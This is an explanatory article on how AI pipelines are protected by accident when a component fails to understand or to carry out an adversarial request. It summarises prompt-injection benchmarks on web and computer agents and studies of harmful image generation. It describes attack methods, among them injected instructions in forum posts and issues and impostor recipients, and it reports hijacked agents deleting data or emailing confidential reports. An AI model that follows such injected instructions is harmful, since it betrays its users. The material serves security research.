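# Accidental safety from component incompetence in multi-model AI systems

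## What does it mean for an AI pipeline to be protected by incompetence?

An AI pipeline is a system in which the output of one AI model or program, called a component, becomes the input of another. Many products that look like a single model are pipelines. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to such products, calls them compound AI systems. In its typical example, software refines the user's query, a language model looks up documents and drafts an answer, and checks for facts and compliance follow before the user sees anything.

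Attackers use adversarial inputs, which are text, sound or images made to get a pipeline to do something its operators forbid. Sometimes the attack fails because a component did not understand the input, or understood it but could not carry out its instructions. An accidental protection is a reduction in harm that comes from a component's failure to understand or act, and that nobody designed, specified or maintains. A designed safeguard is a refusal, filter, permission or other barrier that someone put in place on purpose. The difference matters when a developer swaps in a better component, because developers work hard to remove incompetence and may not know that they are removing a protection with it.

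### An image service, part by part

Take a service that draws pictures from written requests. A simple version has five components.

A prompt filter is a guard, a component whose job is to detect and block harmful inputs or outputs. It reads each request and stops any that break the rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a filter in which a language model compares each request with the company's policy before the image generator receives it.

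Requests that get through go to a prompt rewriter, a language model that turns a few words into a detailed description. In OpenAI's tool for developers, the chat model revises the user's prompt automatically and a separate image model draws the result. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says the feature is on by default for several versions of Imagen, and warns that turning it off may make the image match the request less closely. The rewriter therefore does part of the work of interpreting the request.

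The text encoder then converts the description into numbers, which the image generator uses to draw the picture. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), a 24-billion-parameter model that handles both text and pictures supplies world knowledge and the context of the request, while a separate network handles spatial relationships, materials and composition. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, in which the generator works on a compressed version of the picture and a decoder expands it into pixels. The generator is the executor, the component that carries out the request.

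The last component is another guard, an image checker that inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. For this check, OpenAI uses a model that it trained to reason about its content policy.

### One request, three failures

Suppose a user asks this service for a picture that demeans an ethnic group through an allusion. A human viewer would catch the allusion at once, but the request contains no slur or violence.

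The rewriter may recognise the request as a kind its developer trained it to turn down, and refuse to write a description. A guard may block the attempt, either because the prompt filter catches the wording or because the image checker catches the picture. Or the text encoder may miss the allusion, so that the generator receives something like "people at a market" and draws that. The image checker then correctly approves the picture, because it is harmless.

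Refusals and blocks are both designed safeguards, but they operate in different parts of the pipeline. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers an image model from 2023, lists the chat model's refusals to write certain image prompts separately from the classifiers that screen prompts. A missed allusion would not appear on such a list, because nobody designed it as a safeguard.

Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of all test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. An attack counts as failed whether the pipeline refused, blocked, or misunderstood it, so the rate doesn't show why attacks failed.

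OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 by running prompts it had written to produce forbidden images through the whole service. With one of its two new models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The share of forbidden images shown was similar for sexual content (0.52%) and political content (0.35%), but for different reasons. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and only 9.2% of the political ones, while 90.4% of the political prompts led to a safe image without being blocked.

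OpenAI does not explain why. The rewriter may have softened the requests, the generator may have learned in training to avoid such images, or some component may have misunderstood the requests. Only the last would be accidental protection. Even an inability to draw something may be deliberate, since the company uses classifiers to keep harmful material out of its training data.

The same problem occurs with agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending money. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests a designed barrier, an operating-system kernel that lets an agent call only the functions assigned to its task. Of 358 attacks that had succeeded when the agent had unlimited access, 35 still succeeded with the barrier and 323 failed. The kernel refused a function that the attack needed in 233 cases, or 65% of the 358. The other 90 attacks failed even though the kernel had refused them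 nothing, for instance because the model did not follow the malicious instruction on that run. Counting only the outcomes would therefore credit the barrier with stopping all 323, or 90%. Some of the 90 failures were presumably due to luck rather than incompetence. Another 17 attacks failed without the barrier but succeeded with it, because the model can behave differently from run to run.

Inability can even be mistaken for a deliberate defence. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined agents trained to resist malicious instructions. On harmless tasks, these agents failed at the first step 47–77% of the time, compared with 3% for models without that training. No outside material had reached the agents at that point, so there was nothing to resist. One training method made them produce malformed commands, and another made them refuse tools they were supposed to use. Such agents will not carry out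 many attacks either, so a tester who tried only attacks could mistake their inability for resistance. A better test adds a matched harmless task, one as difficult as the harmful task. If a component fails at both, inability probably explains part of its safety record.

### Who attacks, and what the component fails to do

The attacker in the image example is the user, which is called misuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and a third party hides instructions in material the AI system reads while working for the user, such as a web page. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a security test for web agents, sorts earlier research by whether the user is malicious and whether the environment is.

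The right outcome depends on who is making the attack. If a user asks for something harmful, the agent should not complete the task. If a third party injects an instruction, the agent should ignore it and still complete the user's task. An agent that gets confused by the injected text and does neither has protected its user in a limited sense, but it wouldn't be a viable product because it failed to do what the user asked.

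Testers can also measure an injection attack at its halfway point, when a component starts to act on the adversarial instruction. The hijack rate is the share of test cases that reach this point, and the completion rate is the share of hijacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. In a hypothetical test where 60 of 100 cases are hijacked and the attacker reaches the goal in 6 of those, the hijack rate is 60%, the completion rate is 10% and the attack success rate is 6%.

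A low completion rate suggests that the component understood the instruction at least partly but could not carry it out. Failing to understand an instruction is a different problem, and different improvements fix it. An experiment in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) separates the two in an image system. The researchers left the generator unchanged but gave it the encoding of a rewritten prompt instead of the original, and its pictures then matched the intended content more closely. The generator could already draw the missing content, but the encoding of the original prompt had not conveyed it. The researchers then trained an add-on to the text encoder, with the generator still frozen, so that a short prompt would have the effect of a rewritten one. An operator who had watched this generator produce harmless pictures and concluded that it could not draw harmful ones would have been wrong,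 and might have found out only after a different component was upgraded.

Developers already sort ordinary failures this way. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes an automated system that sends failures caused by missing knowledge back to the training data. When the model has the required ability but misreads the instruction, the system instead refines the input with a better prompt rewriter. Protection that rests on misreading should therefore be more fragile than protection that rests on missing knowledge, because it can be removed without teaching the generator anything.

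### The arithmetic of getting through

For harm to occur, a request has to get past every stage. Write S1 for the event that the request passes stage 1 with its harmful content intact, S2 for the event that it passes stage 2, and so on up to the last stage, n. Then:

P(harm) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × … × P(Sn | S1, …, Sn−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the chance that a request passes one stage, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds no matter how the stages depend on one another.

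Here is the image service again, with 1,000 harmful requests. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Requests arriving | Chance of passing | Stopped here | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | Guard blocks |
| Prompt rewriter | 500 | 80% | 100 | Component refuses |
| Text encoder | 400 | 25% | 300 | Component does not understand |
| Image generator | 100 | 50% | 50 | Component cannot draw it |
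| Image checker | 50 | 20% | 40 | Guard blocks |

The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, so ten harmful pictures reach the user. The service stops the other 990 requests, 350 of them by accident.

A text encoder that understands everything would pass all 400 requests to the generator, which would turn 200 of them into harmful pictures. If the checker still misses 20%, the user sees 40. The chance of harm rises from 1% to 4%, even though no safeguard has changed. The old encoder stopped 300 requests, but losing it adds only 30 harmful pictures, because the later stages stop the rest. The number of requests a component stops is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it provides.

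The true figure may be higher than 4%. The checker's 20% miss rate applied to the pictures that used to reach it, which came from requests blunt enough for a poor encoder to interpret. The 150 new pictures come from subtler requests. If the checker misses 40% of them, 60 get through along with the original 10, and the chance of harm is 7%. Each factor therefore has to be conditional on the stages before it. Measuring every component alone and multiplying the results assumes that a request which gets past one stage is no easier or harder than average for the next, and there is little reason to expect that.

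An earlier component can also supply understanding that a later one lacks. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, the version of DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT first translated all non-English input into English. If an earlier component translates a harmful request into English, an image model's inability to understand the original language offers no protection.

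### Incompetence has two signs

Whether incompetence improves safety depends on which component is incompetent. A weak executor makes a harmful request less likely to succeed, while a weak guard makes it more likely. OpenAI encountered the second problem in early versions of DALL·E 3, where users could describe a forbidden picture in innocent words. The company treated this as a weakness of classifiers that screen only the input, and as a reason to have several layers of protection. The encoder that missed the allusion also failed to detect what the words amounted to, but its failure prevented a harmful picture, whereas the classifier's failure allowed one.

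Making some components more competent can both improve and reduce safety. A rewriter that can refuse requests works as a guard, but it also helps the executor by spelling out what the user meant. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, written for the now retired DALL·E 3, describes a single step that added both descriptive detail and safety guidance to the prompt. A more competent rewriter might refuse more harmful requests but convey those it doesn't refuse more faithfully, and finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

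### Where the phrase comes from

The idea goes back at least to 2024, when *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu et al.), a safety test for video generators, described weak comprehension and generation as "paradoxically enhancing safety" for some kinds of content. A year later, Evtimov and colleagues found that web agents often began to follow a malicious instruction but failed to finish the task, and they called this "security through incompetence". The phrase echoes "security through obscurity", engineers' disparaging term for a system that is safe only while outsiders do not know how it works. An operator can remove the protection of incompetence by installing a better model, whereas obscurity protects a system until an attacker discovers the secret.

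## Why do hijacked web and computer agents often fail to finish the attacker's task?

A web agent operates a browser for its user, and a computer-use agent operates a whole desktop. Both are pipelines in which one program turns the current page into text or a screenshot, a language model chooses the next action, and another program clicks or types. In 2025, Evtimov and colleagues at Meta ran the experiment that gave rise to the phrase "security through incompetence", and it shows where such agents go wrong.

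### The WASP experiment

The team's benchmark, WASP, uses working copies of the forum Reddit and of GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, who can write posts, comments and issues (problem reports) but cannot change the page layout or other people's text. WASP has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on Reddit. They include deleting the user's project, giving a stranger control of it and changing the email address on the user's account. The researchers confirmed by hand that each goal could be achieved on the copied sites.

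The honest user asks for something much simpler, such as commenting on an issue or upvoting a post. Each site has two of these user tasks, and pairing them with the attacker's goals gives 42 combinations. WASP delivers each injected instruction in two ways, for a total of 84 test cases.

Two evaluators score each case. The hijack rate comes from GPT-4o, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task. The attack success rate comes from a fixed rule that checks the final state of the website, for example whether the project still exists.

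| Model | What the model receives | Hijack rate | Attack success rate | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Page text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Page text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Page text and labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| OpenAI o1 | Page text, through tool calls | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

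None of these agents had an extra warning about injected instructions in its prompt. With a warning, the figures for GPT-4o with screenshots fell to 22.6% and 1.2%.

The injections hijacked o1 in 72 of the 84 cases, and o1 reached the attacker's goal in 14. OpenAI had trained this model to give text from web pages the lowest priority, yet it was the easiest to hijack and the most dangerous once hijacked. The other agents in the table finished between one and five attacks each, too few to rank them reliably. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are out of date.

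### Losing the thread

Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand to find out where the attacks broke down. They covered all 21 attacker goals, each paired with the same user instruction, and marked each action as advancing the attacker's goal, the user's goal or neither. In nearly half of the cases, the agent's first action after encountering the injection served the attacker. Some runs then returned to the user's task. Others moved on to irrelevant actions, such as clicking an unrelated part of the page, even while the agent still named the attacker's goal in its written reasoning.

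In one run, the user wanted the agent to comment on a GitLab issue. The agent followed the injection to the account's profile page, where the attacker wanted it to make the profile public. Instead of changing that setting, the agent started looking for the issue again. By then it no longer had the address of the page where it started, so it completed neither task.

The same agents also did poorly on harmless tasks. On an older benchmark that uses the same two sites, GPT-4o succeeded 14–19% of the time and o1 21%. These low scores make inability a plausible explanation for the unfinished attacks, although the harmless tasks were not matched to the attackers' tasks. o1 had a higher success rate than GPT-4o on both.

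### Longer goals, more chances to fail

Most of WASP's attacker goals take several actions. Suppose that an agent must take *k* actions, performs each correctly with probability *p*, and cannot recover from an error. Its chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

P(finish) = p^k

If an agent has an 80% chance (*p*) of getting each step right, it completes a one-step goal 80% of the time but a six-step goal only 26% of the time. With *p* at 95%, it completes the six-step goal 74% of the time. Returning to the user's task partway through also counts as an error, because it leaves the attacker's task unfinished. Real agents sometimes recover from a wrong click, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but it shows how a high hijack rate and a low completion rate can occur together.

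*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It tested agents on an Ubuntu desktop connected to copies of a forum, a file store and a chat service. The 864 test cases combined nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals, each worded four ways. Each agent started on the page that contained the injection, because in early trials GPT-4o often failed to find that page. The researchers ran every case three times and counted an attack as successful if any run succeeded.

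RedTeamCUA also reports an attempt rate, which corresponds to the hijack rate. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of cases and achieved it in 66.2%, a completion rate of about 72%, compared with 8% or less for the same model in WASP. RedTeamCUA counts the best of three runs, which helps the attacker, but much of the difference probably comes from the goals, since many of RedTeamCUA's can be achieved with a single command.

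Whether a hijacked agent finished an attack depended on how many steps it took, not on how serious it was. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 95.2% of the attacks that damaged or altered files and completed 90.5%. It attempted 88.3% of the attacks that stole information but completed none. No agent in the main experiment completed a theft through the forum or the file store, although attempt rates there ran from 8% to 88%. Deleting a file takes one command, whereas stealing its contents means finding the file, extracting the text and sending it somewhere. On the chat service, where sending a message is easy, GPT-4o completed 30% of the thefts. The agents' incompetence therefore did more to protect users' secrets than their files.

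Deliberate safeguards explain some of the other results. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that checks for injections and asks the user to approve critical actions, had an attack success rate of 7.6%. When the researchers simulated an inattentive user who approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9%.

### Memory, screenshots and action formats

In WASP, the harness for GPT-4o (the software around the model, also called scaffolding) gave the model the current page, its address and the user's request. It kept nothing from earlier steps, so an instruction in the text of one page disappeared when the agent moved to another. With this form of injection, GPT-4o started on the attacker's task in 23.8% of cases and never finished it. The harness for o1 kept a few past observations, and o1 finished 23.8% of the same attacks. Memory does not account for the whole gap, because the two models also differ in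 ability, but giving GPT-4o a memory would have removed one obstacle to the attacker.

Screenshots caused a different failure in WASP, whose other form of injection placed the instruction where a screenshot might not show all of it. This injection hijacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81.0% of cases, but the agent completed none of the attacks. Evtimov and colleagues suspect that the agent followed the first part of the instruction without seeing the rest. When the whole instruction was in the visible text, the hijack rate was only 26.2%, but the agent reached the attacker's goal in 7.1% of cases.

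The format in which an agent must write its actions can also affect whether an attack succeeds. In the harness used for GPT-4o, o1 failed at basic harmless tasks because it did not write its actions in a format the software could read, and the researchers left that combination out of their analysis. With a harness based on tool calls, o1 had the highest attack success rate of any agent tested. The switch to tool calls had the opposite effect on GPT-4o mini. Its hijack rate rose from 34.5% to 53.6%, but its attack success rate fell from 2.4% to zero. Its success on the user's own tasks also fell, from 75.0% to 29.8%, which suggests that the agent had become less capable overall.

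A model can also overlook an attack because it cannot take in enough text. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, in tests involving legal documents and correspondence, attacks succeeded between 58% and 66% of the time against agents using GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 30.9% of the time against one using the weaker model OSS-120B. The OSS-120B agent looked safer despite weaker safety training because, according to the paper, the model's limited context (the text it can process at once) caused it to miss the injected content.

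*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of harnesses, paired every attack with a matched harmless task and counted a failed attack as a defence only if the agent could complete the harmless task. By this measure, the harness, the model and the particular combination of the two all had statistically significant effects on security, so a model's score in one harness is weak evidence of how secure it would be in another.

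### Refusal or inability?

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tried to separate refusal from inability by keeping the attack as short as possible, so that it succeeds as soon as the agent clicks one planted button or link. The benchmark pairs each of 18 harmless tasks with each of 35 injections, for 630 cases per model. The tasks run on copies of six sites, including Gmail and Amazon.

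Attacks succeeded in 25% of cases on average across six models, with rates of 13% for GPT-5, 17% for Llama 4 Maverick and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. With no attack present, GPT-5 completed 89% of the harmless tasks and Llama only 22%. GPT-5 was clearly capable of carrying out the attacker's task, so its low attack success rate is good evidence of resistance. Llama's similarly low rate may be due in large part to incompetence.

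Shortening the attack doesn't remove the problem entirely. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, agents encountered the injected text but reached the 35-step limit without finishing the task, apparently because they kept repeating the same actions. TRAP also ends at the click, so it doesn't show how many agents would have completed a longer attack. Korgul and colleagues argue that the click is what matters, because an attacker who has brought the agent to their own site controls everything it sees next.

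They also compared screenshots, page text and the page's underlying code, and found very little difference in attack success or ordinary performance. This seems to conflict with WASP, perhaps because the harness has few chances to cause a failure in a one-click attack.

Hijacked agents sometimes fail more often because they refuse the attacker's task than because they are unable to complete it. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a test of deceptive web pages, 111 of 149 failed attacks on the web agent Agent-E were refusals. The other 38, about a quarter, failed because of timeouts, unresponsive pages or actions on the wrong element. Most attacks still succeeded, at rates of 65–78% depending on the attacker's objective.

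### The same success rate for opposite reasons

Liao and colleagues later tested newer agents on 50 of their cases. This time the agents began at the start of the user's task and had to find their own way to the page with the injection. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 of the attacks succeeded, compared with all 50 when the agent had been placed directly on that page.

The researchers then read the runs and sorted the failures by cause. In the table, "inability" covers both agents that never reached the right page and agents that attempted the attack but could not complete it.

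| Agent | Successful attacks | Inability | Ignored the injection | Detected the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded equally often, 50% of the time, but the unsuccessful attacks failed for different reasons. Those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed mostly because the agent couldn't find the page or finish the job, which protected the user by accident. Claude Opus 4.6 never failed for those reasons. In all 25 unsuccessful attacks, it identified the injection and kept to the user's task. Claude Opus 4.5, which came between the two, had lost nearly all of the accidental protection but detected only three injections, and attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time.

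The 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from 50 cases that the researchers picked because they worked best against earlier agents, so it is not an estimate of the model's general vulnerability. In the legal tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacks on the same model succeeded only 9.5–12.5% of the time. The causes of failure are more useful than the 50% figure, although the "ignored" column is ambiguous because an agent may have rejected the instruction or never noticed it.

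### Are WASP's attacks too weak?

The WASP benchmark's original attacks no longer succeed against recent models, according to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark to test a defence that hides untrusted parts of a page. These models may still be vulnerable to other attacks. WASP's attacks are a fixed set of conspicuously worded texts from 2025, and a model may have learned to recognise that style without learning to resist others.

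An attack can also fail because the user's task doesn't require the agent to read the injection. For example, an agent can post a comment saying "we are working on it" without reading the issue that contains the injection. This kind of failure doesn't show whether the agent would have followed the instruction if it had read it.

Nikolić and colleagues therefore changed the user's task so that the right comment depended on what the issue said. They also made the injected text fit its surroundings better and revised some attacks after failed attempts. Against Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence, the strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time (±8 percentage points), while the agent still completed 97% of the user's tasks. The attack success rate is a rough estimate because there were only 12 attacker goals, but it is enough to show that the original attacks failed partly because they were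 weak.

WASP's main results overstate the hijack rate in one respect, because they are based on an attacker who knows what the user has asked for. When Evtimov and colleagues dropped that assumption, the rate fell from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a defensive prompt, and from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o.

A further objection is that an agent may seem to resist an injection "only because following it is too much work" (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026). WASP's user tasks take one or two steps, while some attacker goals require many steps on other pages. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* adapted 42 WASP tasks and varied how much work the injected instruction required, with goals achievable on the agent's current page, one page away or several pages away. The study combined these levels with six kinds of attack, such as destroying data or weakening a security setting, and added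 a goal that required only clicking a link.

Few attacks succeeded, even though many of those with easier goals should have worked if lack of effort had been the agents' main protection. Two of the 42 attacks (4.8%) succeeded against an agent based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B in three attempts at each, and three (7.1%) succeeded against one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna in a single attempt at each. These numbers are too small to support a comparison of the three levels, but they are evidence against lack of effort as the whole explanation, because some goals needed hardly any effort.

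The same agents were far more vulnerable when the user's task required them to read the injected text. Seip and colleagues adapted 65 RedTeamCUA tasks in which the injected text presents the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's job. They also removed conspicuous wording and web addresses that revealed the test setting, because models had recognised both. Attacks succeeded in 46.2% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 38.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna. The low scores on the adapted WASP tasks therefore do not show that these agents resist injected instructions in general.

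### The newest agents

An agent's incompetence protects the user least when the attack adds no work. In another 78 tasks, Seip and colleagues had the attacker replace a value that the user's task needed, such as the recipient of an email. An agent that can send a report to the right colleague can send it to an impostor just as easily. These attacks succeeded in 43.6% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 38.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

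Agents that work through a text terminal also need fewer steps to carry out an attacker's task, since one command can do what takes many clicks in a browser. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as terminal agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found a mean attack success rate of 19.6%, with a range of 3.2% to 41.9%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of cases, so nearly all the failed attacks ended without an explicit refusal. Scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning were only weakly related to safety.

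Wu and colleagues reported in November 2026 that attacks on web agents succeeded 32.55% of the time across the open-source harnesses they tested. Attacks on commercial agents succeeded less often, but those agents were still vulnerable.

The most recent models in these studies are Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Seip and colleagues tested in October 2026 with Anthropic's standard safety classifiers switched on. They chose ten tasks with attacks they considered hard to resist. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two of the attacks, both times by emailing a confidential sales report to someone posing as a colleague, and completed the other eight user tasks. Claude Opus 5 fell for none and completed all ten user tasks, so it is unlikely that it resisted the attacks because it was unable to carry them out. But ten tasks are very few, since an agent that falls for a quarter of such attacks would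 still fall for none of the ten about one time in 18.

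## Why can image, video and voice systems that understand less do less harm?

The web agents in WASP often understood an attacker's instruction but failed to carry it out. Image, video and voice systems can fail earlier, while interpreting the request, for example when a text encoder misses an allusion.

### How words steer a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture is left. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, describe how text guides this process in recent models. The text encoder turns the prompt into a series of tokens, each a list of numbers. The drawing network divides the noisy picture into patches, and at every step it lets the patches and the text tokens influence one another. In simplified form, one step is

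z_next = D(z, t, f(p))

where z is the noisy picture, t the step number, p the prompt, f the text encoder and D the drawing network. The prompt appears only inside f(p). If the encoder gives two different requests nearly the same numbers, D cannot tell them apart, however well it draws. If D cannot make sense of the numbers, the picture may come out as a jumble.

Some multimodal language models can create pictures as well as interpret them. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) contrasts these unified models with pipelines that use separate models to read text, interpret pictures and create new ones. A unified model does all three with a shared network. In the simplest design, it produces a picture much as it would a sentence, choosing one picture token at a time based on the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. It can use whatever the network has learned about slang, allusion and foreign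 languages while it creates the picture.

The two families overlap. *UniSAFE* (2026) distinguishes unified models that generate images token by token, models that use diffusion, and hybrids that generate text token by token and images by diffusion. Newer diffusion models such as FLUX.2 use large multimodal models as their encoders. How well a system understands a request therefore depends more on which model interprets the text than on whether the system uses diffusion.

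### Seven models and 82,880 pictures

The most direct evidence that better understanding can mean more harm comes from *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal language models: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. They switched off all external safety filters so that the results would reflect the models themselves.

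Their 1,184 prompts came in five sets. The largest was 500 toxic posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. Another set had 404 prompts from Lexica, a site where people share AI pictures and the prompts behind them, and a third had 220 from I2P, an existing research collection. The last two sets had 30 prompts each. One contained short phrases in a fixed template, and the other contained the same requests rewritten by hand as long, detailed sentences.

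Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, 82,880 in all. OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled every picture safe or unsafe, and a prompt's unsafe score is the share of its ten pictures labelled unsafe. On a sample of 400 pictures, the classifier agreed with human judges 89.2% of the time.

The diffusion models had lower unsafe scores than the multimodal models on all five sets. The gap was especially clear on the long sentences, where Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 0.280 and Turbo 0.200, while the multimodal models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus Pro. Janus Pro produced more than twice as many unsafe pictures as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but TokenFlow produced only slightly more.

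One prompt, which used vulgar slang to call a place filthy, shows how the difference can arise. The diffusion models drew the individual words literally, with little connection between them, while Janus and VILA-U drew dirty, run-down places, as the writer meant.

Leng and colleagues then translated the long sentences into Chinese. Both diffusion models scored zero on every prompt, producing damaged or unrelated pictures. Janus averaged 0.183 and VILA-U 0.243. These two also did less harm in Chinese than in English, where they scored 0.373 and 0.460 even after an external filter had removed some of their pictures.

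The zeros are a perfect safety record, but a translation step like the one in ChatGPT's version of DALL·E 3 could end it.

### Did the models refuse?

Many of the diffusion models' pictures were damaged, some showing meaningless patches of colour and others garbled lettering instead of a scene. A developer might in principle have trained a model to respond to forbidden words this way, so the damage alone does not prove that the models were unable to produce the requested pictures.

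To find out, Leng and colleagues took 50 of the forum posts, chosen for their varied and complex language, and wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the offensive words with acceptable ones and keeping the sentence structure. Each model generated ten pictures for each version of every prompt, 7,000 in total. If forbidden words caused the damage, most of it should disappear in the harmless versions.

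| Model | Damaged pictures, harmless prompts | Damaged pictures, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Bagel | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Janus Pro | 0% | 0% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| VILA-U | 0% | 0% |

The models failed at this kind of sentence whatever its content. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large damaged three in four pictures even when the prompt was harmless, and Turbo did slightly worse on the harmless versions of the prompts than on the originals. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, so nearly every failure on those prompts improved the safety score.

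The effect on the score can be large. Let d be the share of pictures that are damaged, and h the share of intact pictures that are harmful. If the classifier passes all the damaged ones, then

unsafe score = (1 − d) × h

Because 80% of its pictures were damaged, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large could not score above 0.20 on these prompts even if every intact picture were harmful. If 30% of intact pictures were harmful for both this model and Bagel, Stable Diffusion would score 0.06 and Bagel 0.29, solely because Bagel produces more intact pictures.

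Applying this correction to the results for all the forum posts shows roughly how much the damage matters. With an external filter in place, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.027 and Bagel 0.144. Dividing each score by the model's share of intact pictures gives 0.14 and 0.15, which are almost equal. But the same calculation gives 0.04 for Turbo and 0.37 for VILA-U, so damage does not fully explain the differences between models. The correction probably also overstates the effect of damage, because the 50 test prompts were harder to parse than the average post.

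The table's failure rate of three in four on harmless sentences is also surprisingly high for a model that people use to make ordinary pictures. A fault in how the researchers ran the model would produce the same pattern, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

### Other explanations for the gap

Even if the damage is real, the comparison does not isolate the effect of understanding. The seven models differ in training data, size and any safety tuning they received, and Leng and colleagues mention differences in data as another cause. Nobody replaced the encoder in one image service with a better one and counted the harmful pictures before and after. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* changed only the encoding and found that the pictures matched their prompts more closely, but it did not test for harmful content.

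TokenFlow produced no damaged pictures from the unsafe prompts, so damage cannot explain its low scores. Leng and colleagues report that it cannot draw explicit sexual images. Its developers may have removed such images from the training data, which would make the protection a designed safeguard, or the data may have happened to contain few of them. In either case, better understanding of the prompt would not remove the protection.

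The ranking also depends on the classifier used for labelling. Leng and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second classifier, which had agreed with human judges only 73.5% of the time. On the long sentences, it gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.383 and Turbo 0.337, both higher than Janus at 0.313. It also gave another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, 0.350 on the long sentences and 0.490 on the short template, where Janus got 0.390. Leng and colleagues conclude that the overall trend holds, and it does for most of the models, but the two families are not cleanly separated.

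The strongest limit on the theory comes from requests that are easy to understand. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested five openly available image models, again with external filters off. Each prompt described a harmful scene in blunt, visual terms and had one main idea. Human judges examined 1,500 of the pictures and found harmful content in 89.2% of those from gory prompts, 47.6% from sexual ones, 46.0% from hate speech, 43.6% from stereotypes and 34.5% from self-harm. The pictures were close in quality to those the same models made from ordinary news captions.

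A model's poor understanding of prompts therefore offers little protection against someone who asks for gore in plain English. It protects mainly against requests that are abstract, convoluted or in a language the encoder cannot interpret, and a persistent user can often rephrase those. This may explain the lower rates for hate speech and stereotypes, which usually depend on what a scene implies. The lower rates could also reflect gaps in the training data or disagreement about what counts as hateful.

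A generator that understands prompts better can also make pictures that are harder to detect as AI-made. Leng and colleagues trained a detector and then gave the generators increasingly detailed harmless prompts. The detection rate fell from 93.4% to 79.9% for TokenFlow and from 98.2% to 87.7% for VILA-U, both multimodal models, but stayed near 99.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a diffusion model. The multimodal models used the extra detail to make more convincing scenes, while the diffusion model's pictures remained crude enough to recognise.

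### Video: hints, sequences and quality

For T2VSafetyBench (2024), Miao and colleagues gave 4,400 harmful prompts in 12 categories to the video generators Pika, Gen2, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora. GPT-4 judged one frame per second of video, and human volunteers made their own assessments.

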